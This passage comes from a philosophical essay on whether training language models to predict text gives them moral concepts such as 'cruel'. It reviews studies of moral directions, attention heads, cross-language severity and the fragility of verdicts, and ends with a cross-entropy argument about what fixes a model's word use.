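There is good evidence that training to predict text is enough for models to sort new cases roughly as people do. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote new pairs of short phrases, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Five people judged which phrase in each pair was better and whether the difference was a matter of morality, self-interest, manners, beauty or evidence. The researchers then gave 14 models five example sentences and had them complete phrases followed by "is a matter of". Depending on the model, the standard given the highest probability matched the one people had chosen in 81 to 92% of cases. Of the 187 pairs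 that involved one of the five standards, 80 were moral, so always answering "morality" would have scored about 43%.

This counts against the strongest version of Roberts's claim, since it shows that a machine can extend evaluative categories without our upbringing. But the models' training text included people's praise, complaints and arguments, so they didn't have to start from neutral descriptions. An anthropologist who spent years listening to members of an honour society would likewise do better than one who had only a list of duels. McDowell could add that a model which learned from such text had picked up something of the insiders' outlook.

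A stricter test would be to remove as much evaluative language as possible from the training text, then teach the model "cruel" from a few thousand neutral descriptions that people had labelled. If the model then applied the word correctly to unfamiliar kinds of case, it would have found the kind of pattern Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe. If the model failed while a similar one learned "painful" or "horse" easily, McDowell would have some evidence that evaluative words are special.

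### Moral categories inside models

A model could also produce the right words by crude association, for example by linking "kick" with "cruel". To test whether models do more than this, several researchers have looked inside them for moral categories. At each layer, a model forms a new representation of the text, called a hidden state. A category may correspond to a direction in the space of these states, so that texts in the category lie further along it.

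Some structure of this kind exists even in the entry a model stores for each word, before it takes the surrounding sentence into account. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) divided the vocabulary of an older model, RoBERTa, into 200 clusters. One cluster included "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible", and another included "fantastic", "amazing" and "magnificent". RoBERTa was trained only to fill in missing words, so the way people write is enough to separate many words of praise from words of blame.

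Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for finer distinctions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each of these foundations, they took about 200 short scenarios and calculated

**v** = (average hidden state for scenarios about care) − (average hidden state for the comparison scenarios)

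and likewise for the other four. They then recorded how far Reddit posts lay along each direction. People had already labelled these posts by moral concern, but the models didn't see the labels.

In all seven models that had only learned to predict text, all five directions matched human judgements, but often only weakly. They separated the relevant posts from the comparison posts by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores formed bell curves of equal width, a post with the label would score higher than one without it about 69% of the time in the best case and 55% in the worst, compared with 50% by chance. Yu and colleagues also chose the layer at which each separation was largest, which inflates the results.

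They also tested whether the directions affect what a model produces, by adding a multiple of **v** to the hidden state while the model answered a questionnaire about moral attitudes. Moving the hidden state towards care raised the model's agreement with statements about care, and moving it the other way lowered that agreement. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the multiple added.

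Yu and colleagues conclude that models learn several distinct moral dimensions from language alone, and they take this as support for the theory that human morality is also plural. This goes further than the evidence, because they chose the five categories themselves, and any two sets of texts that differ in subject would probably yield some direction between them.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined how such directions relate to one another in three models not trained on human preferences. For each of six foundations (the five above and liberty), a simple classifier learned to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, and the direction it used was taken as that foundation's direction. In the main model, the average cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions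 such as past and present tense.

So the categories are distinct but share something. Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether they share morality or just emotional charge, which is a possible explanation because a sentence about betrayal is usually more upsetting than its neutral counterpart. The foundations also showed no sign of falling into the two groups that the theory predicts, one about protecting individuals and one about binding groups together. But this test was very weak, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible *p*-value was 0.10.

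The shared part appeared early. Before training, the average similarity was 0.06 and the classifiers did no better than chance. The similarity reached 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. No one had yet given the model any instructions about how to behave, so this structure must come from the training text.

### Moral judgement or judgement in general

The experiment by Liga and colleagues suggests that these models share something broader than morality. The researchers looked for the attention heads that carry a model's verdicts. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. Suppose a model completes "Comforting the crying child is morally" and then the same sentence with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". The researchers copy one head's output from the first run into the second and measure how much the verdict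 changes. In each of 14 models, they chose the ten heads that seemed most specific to moral verdicts.

These heads mattered just as much for other kinds of judgement. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about prudence, manners, beauty or evidence, averaged 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90. On 400 ethical scenarios from an existing collection, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

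Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are simpler patterns that researchers extract from hidden states. Many features that seemed to detect moral content responded mostly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. Other studies that identify a moral component by comparing moral sentences with neutral ones may have a similar problem.

The models used information about the kind of standard involved, but only a little. Removing the direction that carried this information weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested this way. The models seem to rely mostly on a general way of telling good from bad. People in many language communities also rate words along a good-bad dimension, so a model that learned from their writing could be expected to reproduce it.

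The experiment compared one kind of evaluation with another. It did not separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term such as "cruel", so it does not show the division between description and evaluation that McDowell rejected. The same heads also responded when something good or bad merely happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question, so they are not specific to condemnation.

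*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) describes another distinction inside a model, between judging an act by rules and by its consequences. These are roughly the two standards that regulate "good" on Earth and Moral Twin Earth in Horgan and Timmons's thought experiment. Pushing the hidden state along the relevant directions changed the model's answers about as much as rewriting the question in terms of rules instead of consequences. A single model can apparently represent both standards, and learning to predict text does not limit it to one, since people use both when they write.

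### Similar priorities and different severity

Bilingual tests might show whether a model's moral judgements depend on which community of speakers it is predicting. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave nine models 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Each model received every dilemma in both English and Chinese, and wrote out its reasoning in one language or the other.

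On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of narrators a model judged at fault by an average of 7.2 percentage points, about twice the 3.5-point shift from changing the language of the story. Most models were more lenient in Chinese.

To see what had changed, Li and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's verdicts:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × care + *β*₂ × loyalty + …

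*P* is the probability that the model blames the narrator. The terms after *β*₀ measure how prominent each moral concern is in the story, and the weights *β*₁, *β*₂ and so on measure how much each concern affects the verdict. *β*₀ measures how severe the model is overall. If a model blames 40% of narrators in stories of a certain kind and *β*₀ falls by 0.5, it will blame about 29% of them, even though the weights stay the same.

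The order of the weights hardly depended on the language, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 and a minimum of 0.82. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in a list of seven gives a correlation of 0.89 with the original order. Severity varied much more with the language. Li and colleagues describe this as a change in how harshly models judge rather than in what they prioritise.

This resembles the village where everyone agrees that "greedy" depends on the owner's share of the catch, but the limit could be four tenths or six tenths. However, the same model produced both sets of verdicts after training on a mix of English and Chinese text, so the two languages can't be treated as independent communities that converged on the same priorities. Other language models, including some of those under test, also rated how prominent each concern was, and any bias they shared could make the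 priorities look more stable. With only English and Chinese, nobody can tell whether models are more lenient in Chinese because of how Chinese speakers write or because they are more lenient in every language except English.

### When rewording reverses a verdict

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, kept to one language and changed how each story was told. They took 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum, rewrote them in 11 ways, and collected 129,156 verdicts from four models.

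Trivial edits to a story, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since the models changed 4 to 13% of their verdicts when given the identical story again. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%. Changing the format of the task had an even larger effect. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions within the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time.

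A change of viewpoint is sometimes relevant, because people telling their own story have a motive to leave things out, and a careful reader allows for this. It is much harder to defend a verdict that depends on where the instructions appear.

Irrelevant text can have a large effect too. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, 2026) put short passages about unrelated experiences, such as noticing a foul smell, before moral choices. In one of four models, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the moral option by more than 30% on average, even where the right choice was obvious. Pleasant and neutral passages also lowered it in that model, so the unpleasantness accounts for only part of the effect. The other models changed less, and GPT-4.1's judgements of other people's behaviour did not change significantly.

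These results don't show that models apply moral words less consistently than descriptive ones. Testing that would require rewording stories in the same ways and asking descriptive questions too, such as whether the narrator was angry or the house was large. The results do suggest where learning to predict usage leaves a word's application unsettled. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most often in ambiguous cases, especially those where nobody was clearly to blame. People presumably disagree about many of these cases too. If writers who face similar stories split evenly between two verdicts, a model that predicts them perfectly will give each verdict a probability of one half, and almost any change in wording could change which verdict it favors.

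### Which models had only predicted text

After the first stage of training, companies usually train models further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the models' responses. This makes the results harder to interpret, because rewarding certain moral answers can make a model consistent whether or not ordinary usage would have.

The models in Reblitz-Richardson's study had no such training, and neither did RoBERTa. Yu and colleagues and Liga and colleagues each compared seven models without this training with seven that had it. Yu and colleagues found that the training changed the moral directions but did not create them, and that its effects depended on which company made the model. In one Llama model it made care, one of the five moral foundations, much easier to separate, while in one Qwen model it made all five harder. Liga and colleagues found that the same heads served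 moral and other judgements before and after the training.

The studies of Chinese and English, of rewording and of distractors all used models that were trained further after learning to predict text. The correlation of 0.88 might therefore come partly from raters who rewarded the same priorities in both languages. The further training could also have produced the differences in severity. The model described in *Rule vs. Consequence* was least accurate on permissive verdicts that appealed to consequences, which would fit a bias from training on human preferences.

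There is therefore fairly good evidence that text prediction alone produces moral categories, but we know much less about how stable a model's moral judgments would be without further training. Even models that haven't had that training are an imperfect comparison, because the web text they learn from now includes writing by chatbots.

### What text prediction ties a model to

The mathematics of training shows what keeps a model's use of "cruel" in place. Let *p*(*w*) be the share of writers who would use the word *w* next in a certain context, and *q*(*w*) the probability that the model gives it. Training reduces the average loss,

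−Σ *p*(*w*) × log *q*(*w*)

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Suppose that 80% of writers complete "Keeping a dog on a chain all winter is" with "cruel", and 20% with "normal". A model that gives these same probabilities has a loss of 0.50, while one that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

Now suppose attitudes change and only 30% of writers choose "cruel", though the dogs may be as cold and hungry as before. The first model's loss rises to 1.19. Further training on the new text would bring it down to 0.61 by moving the probability of "cruel" to 30%. Without that training, the model will go on using the word as people used to.

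The same formula applies to "edible". A model trained only on text has never eaten a mushroom, but the results of eating mushrooms have already corrected how the people who wrote the text use the word, and the model benefits indirectly. For "cruel", too, the model can benefit only from corrections that the writers received. Corrections from a vet carry information about dogs, while those from disapproving neighbours carry information about the neighbours.

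Agreement between models is weak evidence that the world constrains moral words, because shared text could explain it. Shared text could also explain the agreement behind the Platonic representation hypothesis. Researchers could make a better comparison by training one model on the writings of a society that admired revenge and another on those of a society that condemned it, choosing societies that had as little contact with each other as possible. They could then check whether "cruel" differed more between the models than "cold" or "painful" did.

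### Predicting what people care about

A defender of the convergence argument can reply that to predict text, a model has to anticipate the events it describes, including what people will do. In novels and news reports, people who discover a betrayal end friendships, and workers who think a dismissal is unfair go on strike. Representing what people care about helps a model predict such actions. On this view, "betrayal" is useful in much the same way as "tree", because both help to predict a great deal of what happens.

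Moral words can help a model predict actions as well as other moral words. For example, a model might predict that an employee will resign after a humiliating meeting, and that prediction could be wrong even if everyone agreed to call the meeting humiliating. Models of very different societies would probably also need similar representations of the central cases of harm, because almost everyone tries to avoid severe pain and reacts badly to losing a child.

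But the model needs to represent what people care about, and it can do this without caring about the same things. A blackmailer has to know what a victim finds shameful, but need not find it shameful himself. A model can treat our values as facts about us, like the visitor to Earth who needs a shorthand for whatever humans call "good". It can also represent several sets of values at once, since the web contains text by hunters who call a quick shot humane and by vegans who call it cruel. To predict both groups, the model should represent how each uses these words, and deciding which group is right would not improve its predictions.

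Values can also change. If the members of an honour society gradually stop minding insults, a model that still predicts duels will often be wrong about them, and training on new text will shift its predictions. The error depends on what people do as well as what they say, so this is a case of world prediction. But the training would correct the model's beliefs about the members and leave open whether they were right to stop minding. The old concept of dishonour would still be useful for predicting how novels from their grandparents' time end.
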